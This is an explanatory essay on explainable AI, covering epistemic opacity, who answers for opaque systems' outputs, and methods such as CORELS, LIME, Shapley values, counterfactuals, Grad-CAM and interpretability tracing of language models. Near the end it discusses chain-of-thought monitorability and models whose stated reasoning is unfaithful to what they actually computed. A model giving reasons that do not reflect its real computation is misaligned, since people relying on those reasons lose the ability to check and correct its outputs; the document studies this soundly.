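# Explainable AI and the user who must vouch for an opaque system's output

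## What is opacity, and what does a user vouch for?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a group of methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output, or how the system generally behaves. Part of the demand for it comes from people who must vouch for what such systems produce, such as a doctor who enters a diagnosis that an image classifier suggested, a lawyer who files a brief that a language model drafted, or a scientist who publishes a result that came out of a neural network. They vouch for the output by putting their name to it, so that others may rely on it and may ask them to answer for it. Often they cannot trace how the system arrived at it.

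The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme on this problem in 2016, managed by David Gunning. Early on, Gunning met intelligence analysts who worked for the US government. He recalled in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* that one of them told him machine learning algorithms were recommending items for her to look into. She had to put her own name on any recommendation that went forward, and she would take the blame if it was wrong. This is one user's remark, reported second-hand, so it cannot show how common the complaint was, but DARPA built its programme around people in her position.

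DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was meant to help end users who depend on a system's decisions or recommendations and therefore need to understand the rationale for them. Its first example is an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm picked out certain activity for investigation. DARPA wanted new or modified machine learning techniques that would produce more explainable models without giving up much performance, interfaces for presenting the explanations, and a review of what psychologists know about explanation. The stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA expected this to be hard because the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while decision trees were easy to follow but less accurate.

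In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe how the analyst has to weed out the algorithms' frequent false alarms. The data also drift, so patterns learned earlier stop fitting. She must judge whether each item supports or contradicts her hypothesis, and whether to report it. Gunning and Aha also hold that the worth of an explanation must be measured through experiments on people, not just by inspecting the model. These experiments compare how users perform, what they believe about the system and how far they trust it, with and without the explanation.

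### What a signature covers

DARPA hoped that explanations would account for individual decisions, show the system's overall strengths and weaknesses, give a sense of how it would behave in future, and perhaps help the user correct its mistakes. Knowing why a system flagged one video clip is different from knowing how good it is at flagging clips, and a user who signs off on a system's output can likewise be vouching for different things.

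Gunning and Aha use the example of a system that labels a stretch of video as two trucks performing a loading activity. An analyst who passes this label on may be vouching for the output, meaning that the video shows trucks being loaded. She may be vouching for the tool, meaning that the classifier is dependable on footage of this sort. Or she may be vouching for her own conduct, meaning that she used the tool with due care, examined what she could, and knew the tool's limits.

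Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of clips that show a loading and 95 percent of clips that don't, and that 20 clips out of 1,000 show one. It will flag 19 of those 20, along with 49 of the other 980, so only 19 of its 68 flags, or about 28 percent, will be right. The classifier is dependable in that it labels most clips correctly, but an analyst who vouched for every flag because of the 95 percent figure would be wrong most of the time.

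The reverse also happens. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat. A human reviewer watches the footage, sees no weapon and dismisses the flag. The reviewer does not know what went wrong inside the system and does not need to, because the footage shows that the man is unarmed. A user can also take every reasonable precaution and still vouch for a false output, so her claim that she took care can be true even when her claim about the output is false.

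Different people tend to have the evidence for each claim. The user may be able to check the output herself, if she has the footage or the source document. Evidence about the tool comes from tests over many cases, which the supplier (the firm that built or sold it) or the deployer (the organisation that put it to use) usually carries out. In medicine, there is a dispute over which kind of evidence a clinician needs before she uses an opaque device's output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two views. On the Validation View, she may use the output if the device has passed the kind of testing that drugs and other devices undergo. On the Explanation View, she also needs an account of why the device produced this output. Validation provides evidence about the tool, while an explanation, if it works, provides some information about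 the case in front of her.

### Opaque to whom?

The analyst cannot see how the algorithm got from the data to the recommendation. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions of this condition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those relevant to knowledge of its result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

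A single missing element is enough for ordinary opacity, which can go away as a person learns. A student may find a proof opaque in October and transparent in December. Learning doesn't remove essential opacity, because it depends on what the person is capable of knowing. Humphreys thought that most computational science was essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

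A yes-or-no test of this kind offers only coarse guidance to someone deciding whether to sign. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the definitions allow for degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque to the same person over time. On this reading, essential opacity means that a given person cannot reduce her ignorance of the process below a certain level, however hard she works. She may still be able to reduce it a good deal from where it is now.

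Which elements are relevant depends on the person. Humphreys mentions a mathematical proof in which one reader regards a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. Zednik (2019) develops this point in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. For Zednik, an element might be a step in turning inputs into outputs, and it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final output. People with different abilities and goals need different elements, so a system is opaque only relative to a particular agent and task.

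Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates how risky a loan would be. A bank teller needs to know what to enter in the fields for income, date of birth and address, and that the risk score is the figure to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know the internal variables that connect the fields to the score. Back-office staff, who use the score to accept or reject the application, are in the analyst's position, and the engineer's variables would help them little. Epistemic transparency, the degree to which a person can know the elements that matter, therefore depends on the person and the purpose.

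Zednik asks what someone needs in order to explain a system's behaviour, but someone who vouches for an output mainly needs to judge whether it is right. The facts that explain an output are not always those that would show it to be wrong.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Humphreys's first definition covers any ignorance of the relevant elements, whatever the cause. For practical purposes the cause matters a great deal, because it determines the remedy. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) 

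relays a division by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who separates secrecy, complexity that takes specialist skill to understand, and a "natural" opacity that comes with some deep learning methods.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. For example, a lender's scorecard might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments, while the supplier withholds the point values to protect its investment. Anybody could follow the scorecard if the supplier disclosed those values.

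Lack of training is a different obstacle. A reader who works in operations research gave an example in the comments under a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. Managers who use a linear optimisation model (a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints) mostly cannot predict the answer from the inputs. An expert can examine the case, show how the inputs combined to give that answer, and explain the model's rules. The managers can therefore overcome this obstacle by taking a course or asking a colleague.

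A system can also be hard to follow simply because it is complex. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined far more positions than anyone could follow during a game. *Public Constitutional AI* notes that its programmers could still audit it afterwards and work out why it had chosen a move. The line between such complexity and opacity proper is not sharp, since Humphreys himself traced the opacity of simulations to their speed and complexity. Deep Blue differs from an opaque system because somebody with enough time could find the steps that mattered and say what they meant.

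### Language models

A commercial language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then adjusted to answer requests. A lawyer who uses one usually faces all of these obstacles, because the supplier keeps much of the system private, the lawyer has no training in machine learning, and the network is enormous. Even if the supplier disclosed its files and the lawyer hired the supplier's best engineer, much of the problem would remain.

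Wood and Rebera hold that such models are opaque both in practice and in principle. In practice, there are too many weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and connections between them for anyone to examine, and suppliers may replace a model before a full review is finished. In principle, the training process has written part of the program, and there may be nobody who knows which elements come from human instructions and which the system picked up statistically from data. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports, distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code realises it, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. An engineer can have the code and a complete record of the run and still not know how the algorithm functions as a whole.

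One reason is that the numbers may not correspond to anything a user would recognise. Humphreys later called this representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives the example of features that the machine constructs itself, which may stand for quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field. A scientist could then read every number and still be unable to say how the model accounts for the phenomenon.

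Schliesser contrasts language models with aircraft. An airliner is also too complex for a passenger to understand, but it carries recorders, and after a crash investigators may reassemble the wreckage and work out the cause. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time, and Schliesser doubts that they could always do so afterwards. In reply to a commenter, he declined to rule out that future developments will make the steps easier to audit, and that caution seems right. Zednik likewise reads essential opacity as a practical limit, set by time, money and computing power, which better techniques of analysis could reduce.

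Language models, unlike chess computers, produce fluent explanations of their own answers. When a human expert explains why a solution works, listeners usually take the explanation as a sign that the expert understands it. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), that inference is unsafe when a system's relation to its own outputs is opaque. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the related worry that evaluation becomes the user's job while also becoming easier to skip. For example, a user has little reason to pause before signing a draft brief that reads like a careful lawyer's work.

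None of this proves that people should avoid opaque systems. In an earlier post, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), Schliesser recalls that physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate with large numbers of random samples, although some were inscrutable in practice. One defence of this practice is computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable computational process can justify belief in its output even if nobody knows how it works.

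### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

People also depend on human experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made this point in a comment on Schliesser's post on opacity, and Schliesser agreed that it was the same kind of opacity. Another commenter was less sure, because people who adopt language models tend to assume they can do without a training period or anything like peer review, and because they are far less familiar with AI than with one another.

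To rely on a thing is to expect it to perform and to act on that expectation. If a kitchen scale gives the wrong weight, the cook is annoyed and buys another. To trust a person, in the fuller sense, is also to expect something of her motives and commitments. If a colleague promised to check the figures and did not, she has let people down and owes them an explanation. Holm uses a distinction of this kind, citing the philosopher Katherine Hawley, to clarify the debate about "trust" in medical AI. An opaque system cannot have the right motives, so nobody can trust it in the fuller sense. It can still be reliable, and the important question is when a clinician is justified in using its output.

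Gunning's hope that users would develop a "calibrated" idea of when to use a system concerns reliance in this sense. The people who read the analyst's report also rely on the algorithm indirectly, but they trust the analyst. By signing the report, she made a commitment to them that the algorithm did not. She may in turn be trusting people she has never met, such as the supplier's engineers who vouched for the tool's test results.

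### Cause, answerability and blame

In everyday use, "responsibility" can mean several things. A person or a storm is a cause of an outcome if it helped bring the outcome about. A person is answerable for an outcome if they owe others an account of it, and only someone who can give reasons can be answerable. A person is to blame if they fell short of what others could reasonably expect, so that a reprimand or a penalty is fitting.

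A minister may have to answer for an error that her department made before she arrived, even though she did not cause it and is not to blame for it. If a doctor gives a standard drug to a patient with an allergy that no test could have revealed, he is a cause of the harm and owes the family an account, but he is not to blame.

Suppose the analyst reports two trucks loading weapons and the crates turn out to hold furniture. The algorithm's flag and her decision to forward it both helped cause the false report. Wood and Rebera maintain that machines execute processes and do not, strictly speaking, decide or act. If so, the algorithm can only be a cause of the mistake. The analyst is answerable because she signed. Whether she is also to blame depends on how much footage she had, how long she had to look at it, and whether anyone had told her how often the system raised false alarms. If her agency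 gave her hundreds of flags an hour and no error rates, it may deserve some of the blame.

According to what philosophers call the epistemic condition, a person is morally responsible for an act only if she knew, or could have known, what she was doing. Some fear that opaque systems will produce responsibility gaps, harms for which nobody is fittingly responsible. The analyst described something closer to the opposite, a workplace where she would be blamed regardless of what she could have known. Holm argues that clinicians must be able to justify the evidence they bring to a patient, and that anyone with such a duty should have the means to fulfil it.

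## How do explanation methods try to make an output assessable?

A clinician who has to justify using an output needs something she can examine, and researchers have developed several kinds of explanation to provide it. Local explanations address a single output, such as why the system flagged a particular video clip. Global explanations describe how the system generally behaves, including which features of a clip usually lead to a flag.

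In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that people responsible for particular outputs need local explanations. In his example, an algorithm rates an employee's performance as "very bad", and the employee will probably lose the job. Before firing anyone, a manager would want to know which considerations led to this rating. Learning that the algorithm generally looks at emails sent and customer surveys would help much less. Robbins thinks global explanations mainly interest people choosing between models. That seems slightly too strict, because the analyst whose flags were right only 28 percent of the time also needed to know something about her tool, although she lacked an error rate rather than an explanation.

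Some models are simple enough for people to read, so they serve as their own explanations. When nobody can understand a model directly, developers add a post-hoc explanation, which they produce after the fact.

### Models simple enough to read

Robbins describes a simple loan model that approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone else. A bank employee can read these rules, apply them to an applicant, and see why the model rejected him and what would have led to approval.

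The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) compares two ways of predicting whether a person will be arrested again after release. One is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on more than 130 factors and is widely used in US bail and parole decisions. The other is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida.

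A person could have written those rules by hand, but they came from a machine learning algorithm called CORELS. It searches for the list *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

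Readability does more for a judge than show the reason for a score. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas anyone who reads the three rules can see what they leave out. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

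Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations in general. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, so a simpler explanation has to differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user can't tell whether her case is one of them. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs correctly may use different features from the model. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

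Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. DARPA expected the most accurate methods to be the least explainable, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes a typical trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She points out that DARPA's chart of it had no numbers on its axes and did not come from data. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more from readable models, which revealed faults in the data that it could then correct. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well.

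She also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Any dataset is finite, so many different models may fit it about equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. Accurate, readable models are therefore likely to exist in many fields, but one isn't guaranteed in any particular field, and finding one may take a lot of work.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues instead that readable models cannot adequately capture many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, illustrates the dilemma with two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. A readable model with five variables detects 75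 percent of arrests, while an opaque one with hundreds of variables detects 85 percent. The example leaves out how many false alarms each model raises, which a hospital would also need to know. One reply in *Stop comparing spells* is that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little effort into the readable model.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. The COMPAS comparison shows that courts could replace a secret score with a public one, but not that short rules can match a deep neural network, because COMPAS is opaque mainly through secrecy. Rudin herself notes that it would be readable if its owner published it. For images, she describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts it has learned, such as a sparrow's head or throat. It was about as accurate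 as the ordinary networks it was based on. However, nobody has a list of rules that can draft a legal brief, so a lawyer who wants a machine-written draft has no readable alternative to an opaque system.

Even a readable model can mislead someone who reads off its steps. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations found this way can contain many redundant conditions. Suppose an applicant to Robbins's bank earns 4,000 euros and has no debt. His path through the rules has three conditions: he does not earn more than 5,000, he earns more than 3,000, and he has no debt. The first played no part in his approval, since a higher salary would also have got him the loan. Such redundancy is easy to see with two rules but not with fifty, and *No silver bullet* recommends computing explanations for readable models too.

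### Local surrogates

Rudin points out that an explanation must differ from the model somewhere, but it may still be accurate near the case at hand. Local surrogate methods rely on this by approximating a complicated model with a simple one that only has to match it for inputs similar to the user's. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any model, because it only needs to submit inputs and record outputs.

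Suppose a classifier has labelled a document as being about atheism. LIME proceeds as follows:

1. It breaks the document into parts that a person can recognise, in this case words. For a photograph it would use patches of similar pixels.
2. It creates thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the words removed.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
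4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It selects a small number of words, perhaps six or ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from their presence or absence.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation, and the user sees them as a short bar chart with the words highlighted in the text. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME chooses the explanation

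$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *x* is the original document, *f* is the classifier and *g* is a candidate explanation from a family *G* of simple models. Each altered copy is *z*, and *z′* records which words it still contains. The weight π is larger for copies closer to *x*, so 𝓛 measures how badly *g* matches *f* near *x*. The term Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out explanations with more than ten words.

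LIME and CORELS both look for something simple that fits well, but CORELS fits its rules to what happened to real people, whereas LIME fits its explanation to the classifier's output. Because LIME's formula doesn't include the document's true label, the explanation can fit the output very well even when the output is wrong.

Such an explanation may still reveal a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test posts. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was right on only 57.3 percent of web pages from outside the original collection. It could still label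 any given post correctly, so the explanation was better evidence about the classifier than about a particular label.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was unusually easy to recognise once the explanations pointed to it, because everyone knows that a snowy background doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf.

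Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a system that diagnoses flu. LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, and she compares this with what she knows about flu. The explanation is local, meaning it identifies which parts of the input pushed this particular output up or down. It can fail when the parts are of the wrong kind. For example, deleting patches of a photograph won't reveal that a classifier labelled it "retro" because of its brownish tint. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's random sampling also introduces some uncertainty.

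### Shapley attributions

Shapley attributions also give each feature a number, but they require the numbers to add up to the output. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to explanation in a method called SHAP. The features are the players, and what they share is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The share of feature *i* is

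$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset that leaves out feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket contains the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights the subsets so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

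Suppose a hospital system estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate overnight. With no information about the patient, its estimate is 20 percent. High blood lactate alone raises the estimate to 50 percent, and rapid breathing alone raises it to 30 percent. With both, the estimate is 80 percent.

| Order in which the features arrive | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 to 50: +30 | 50 to 80: +30 |
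| B, then A | 30 to 80: +50 | 20 to 30: +10 |
| Average | +40 | +20 |

The doctor sees that lactate added 40 points and breathing added 20, which together account for the whole rise from 20 to 80.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must receive zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They also show that LIME's explanations have the same additive form, but that its usual settings can violate some of these conditions. With a particular weighting of the altered copies of the input, LIME's regression yields the Shapley values.

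The attributions divide the output among the inputs whether or not the output is right, so they can't show whether 80 percent is correct. Suppose the hospital followed up 1,000 patients with this score and found that only 300 had deteriorated. The system would have greatly overstated the risk, yet the doctor would still have seen 40 points for lactate and 20 for breathing. Even if the hospital had trained the system on scrambled records, so that its scores had no connection with anyone's health, the attributions would still have added up.

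The averages also hide how features work together. Lactate alone adds 30 points and rapid breathing alone adds 10. The other 20 of the 60 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally between the two. Without lactate, the score would be 30 percent, the figure for rapid breathing alone, but a doctor who sees "+40" for lactate might conclude that it would be 40 percent.

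The numbers are usually estimates. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software evaluates only a sample. Most models also need a value for every feature, so the software fills in those it treats as unknown. It often uses values from other patients and assumes that features are independent, which can create unrealistic combinations, such as a newborn's age with an adult's weight.

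### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. A doctor who wants to know what the score would be without the high lactate is asking for one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, an applicant was refused a loan because his income was £30,000, but would have received it if he had earned £45,000.

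To find one, the software holds the model fixed and searches for a new input *x′* by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is large when the output for *x′* is far from the desired output *y′*, such as an approval. The second measures how far *x′* is from the person's actual data *x*. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that adds up the changes to all features, each divided by how much that feature usually varies. This tends to produce explanations in which only one or two features change.

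Whether these explanations are usable depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a cruder distance measure, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and minus 1.6 for another. With the recommended measure, and with race restricted to the two categories in the data, the results were usable. One student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. Another, who was black, would have needed a score of 33.5 and to be white, which revealed that the network's prediction for that student depended on race.

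*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* stresses that a counterfactual shows only some of the things an output depends on, so one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. A counterfactual also does not show what would happen in the world if an input changed, because the method uses no model of cause and effect. Another network in the paper estimated diabetes risk, and one woman's counterfactual was that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This does not mean that changing her insulin would change her risk of diabetes.

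Wachter and colleagues wrote mainly for people subject to a decision, who may want to contest it or do better next time. But a loan officer who signs a refusal can learn from a counterfactual only that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, not whether that threshold is right. Rudin adds that the officer may have relevant information that is not in the database, and a counterfactual does not help him combine it with the score. It can, however, help with errors in the database. If the applicant earns £46,000 and a clerk typed the wrong figure, the officer can see that the mistake changed the outcome.

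### Heat maps

An image has no columns labelled "income" or "lactate", so explanations of image classifiers usually highlight regions of the picture. The user sees the original image with a coloured overlay that is brightest where the image contributed most to the label. For the video label from the first section, a good overlay might highlight the trucks and the people carrying crates.

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works on convolutional networks, which process an image through a series of layers. By the last convolutional layer, the network has turned the image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM then calculates how much the score for a chosen label, such as "cat", would change with small changes in each grid. It averages these sensitivities to get one weight per grid,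 and combines the grids:

$$L^{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^{c} A^{k}\Bigr)$$

*A^k* is the *k*-th grid and α is its weight for label *c*. ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only the areas that count in favour of the label. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which the software enlarges and lays over the picture.

A heat map therefore shows where in the image the support for a label came from, but not what the network did with that area. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky and two maps, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical. Someone who saw only the first would probably find it convincing because it highlights the dog, but the second does too.

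This criticism applies to some methods more than others. Selvaraju and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier techniques, whose maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly the same, and designed Grad-CAM to distinguish between them. In a picture containing both animals, it highlights the cat for one label and the dog for the other. They acknowledge that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" specifically, so they combine it with a finer technique that brings out details such as the stripes.

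Heat maps are most informative when they highlight something that should not matter. Rudin discusses a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. She believes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. If the map highlights the lung, the radiologist learns less, because a network can focus on the relevant area and still get the diagnosis wrong.

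### Language models

Methods that divide a score among inputs are awkward to apply to language models. A draft brief is thousands of words long, and each word depends on those before it, so there is no single number to divide. Users and researchers mostly use three other sources of explanation: the reasons a model generates when asked, the reasoning it generates before answering, and the activity inside the network.

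The simplest method is to ask the model for an explanation. If it recommends that a client settle a case, the lawyer can ask why and will get a few paragraphs of reasons, which the model generates in the same way as any other text. LIME at least fits its explanation to the model's outputs on altered inputs, but no comparable step ties these reasons to the computation that produced the recommendation. The lawyer can still judge the reasons as arguments. If they rest on a limitation period that she knows has expired, she has found a problem with the advice, regardless of how the model produced it.

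Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, these steps can affect the answer, because the model takes them as input when it composes it. Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model needs this text as working memory. If so, a reader could see at least part of what went into the answer. They also warn that changes in how developers train models could remove this opportunity. The lawyer can use the steps to look for where an argument goes wrong. Researchers have to test separately how faithful the steps are, meaning how closely they match what the model actually did.

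Researchers can trace a model's internal features without relying on the model's own account. A feature here is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to some concept, such as a place or a grammatical form. Researchers find features with dictionary learning, which breaks the network's activity into a large collection of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They can then trace how some features activate others on the way to an answer.

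*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how a model made by the AI company Anthropic completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the trace showed features for Texas becoming active between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the Texas features helped produce the original answer and did not merely accompany it. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

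Such traces require access to the inside of the model and specialists to interpret them, while a lawyer normally sees only text. They also show only how the model reached its answer. If the network had stored a false association between Texas and Houston, a trace could show clearly how it arrived at the wrong capital, but a reader who didn't know the right one couldn't tell from the trace that the answer was wrong.

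Robbins doubts that users of generated text need to know what led to it. In his view, a text succeeds if it serves its purpose, and people must check its assertions. This fits the brief quite well, since the court will care whether the cited cases exist and support the argument. It fits the advice to settle less well, because that advice is partly a judgement, like deciding who is the best candidate for a job. Robbins himself holds that nobody can independently verify such judgements, because people reasonably disagree about the considerations and how to weigh them. The lawyer would therefore need to know which considerations the advice was based on.

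### Deciding about one output

Suppose the doctor has to decide tonight whether to move the patient with the 80 percent score to intensive care. If the model is simple enough to read, she can see how it calculated the score and what it left out, such as a drug he started this morning. If it is opaque, she can use LIME or Shapley values to learn that the score depends mostly on the lactate reading. She may know that the blood sample stood for hours before the laboratory tested it, which can raise lactate. If so, she needs the counterfactual score, which is 30 percent without the high lactate.

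Here the explanations helped her reject a bad output, but only because she knew about the blood sample. If both readings had been correct, she would have learned why the system gave 80 percent and when it would have given something else, but not whether the patient was really in that much danger. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it represents. Oh thinks that even approximate explanations of a model can improve understanding of the phenomenon, if scientists treat them as hypotheses and test them. A research team could spend several months investigating whether high lactate and rapid breathing are especially dangerous in combination, but the doctor has to decide tonight.

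She can look for information elsewhere tonight. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary cases in which an AI system made a recommendation. The participants described 60 different actions they would take, drawing on 12 kinds of information. Some actions, such as calling the pharmacist or talking to another teacher, would bring in evidence the system did not have. Others would only change how the user felt. When asked what they would do after seeing which variables the model had used, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

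A list of variables justifies that extra trust only if the doctor finds something in it that she can check against the patient. The most relevant evidence for the 80 percent figure would be a record of how many earlier patients with similar scores deteriorated, which none of these explanation methods provides.

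## Do explanations report what the system actually did?

Suppose the doctor moves her patient to intensive care and writes in his notes that high lactate and rapid breathing put him at risk. She has adopted the system's explanation as her own reason, and her colleagues will rely on it. Now suppose the score of 80 percent came from something else, such as somebody having ordered a blood test at three in the morning. The patient may still be in danger, but the reason in his notes did not affect the score. If his lactate falls overnight, her colleagues will wrongly expect the system to rate him as safer.

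An explanation may be plausible, meaning it fits what the reader already knows, without being faithful to what the system did. Doctors know that high lactate is dangerous, so an explanation that cites it may seem plausible to them even if the system didn't use it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what makes a model's written reasoning faithful. Each step must affect the answer, so if reversing a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step didn't contribute to it. The answer must depend on the stated reasons and not on some unstated source. The explanation must also include every critical factor, though not every internal computation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, because the model itself can reason badly.

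An unfaithful explanation of a wrong output may hide a mistake that a faithful one could expose, because it offers good reasons that the system didn't use. Faithfulness matters a great deal when a lawyer accepts a step she can't check because she believes that a dependable system relied on it. It matters less if she checks every reason herself and vouches for the argument as her own.

### Randomisation tests

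One way to test whether a heat map depends on the network is to damage the network and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as did maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to each pixel. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

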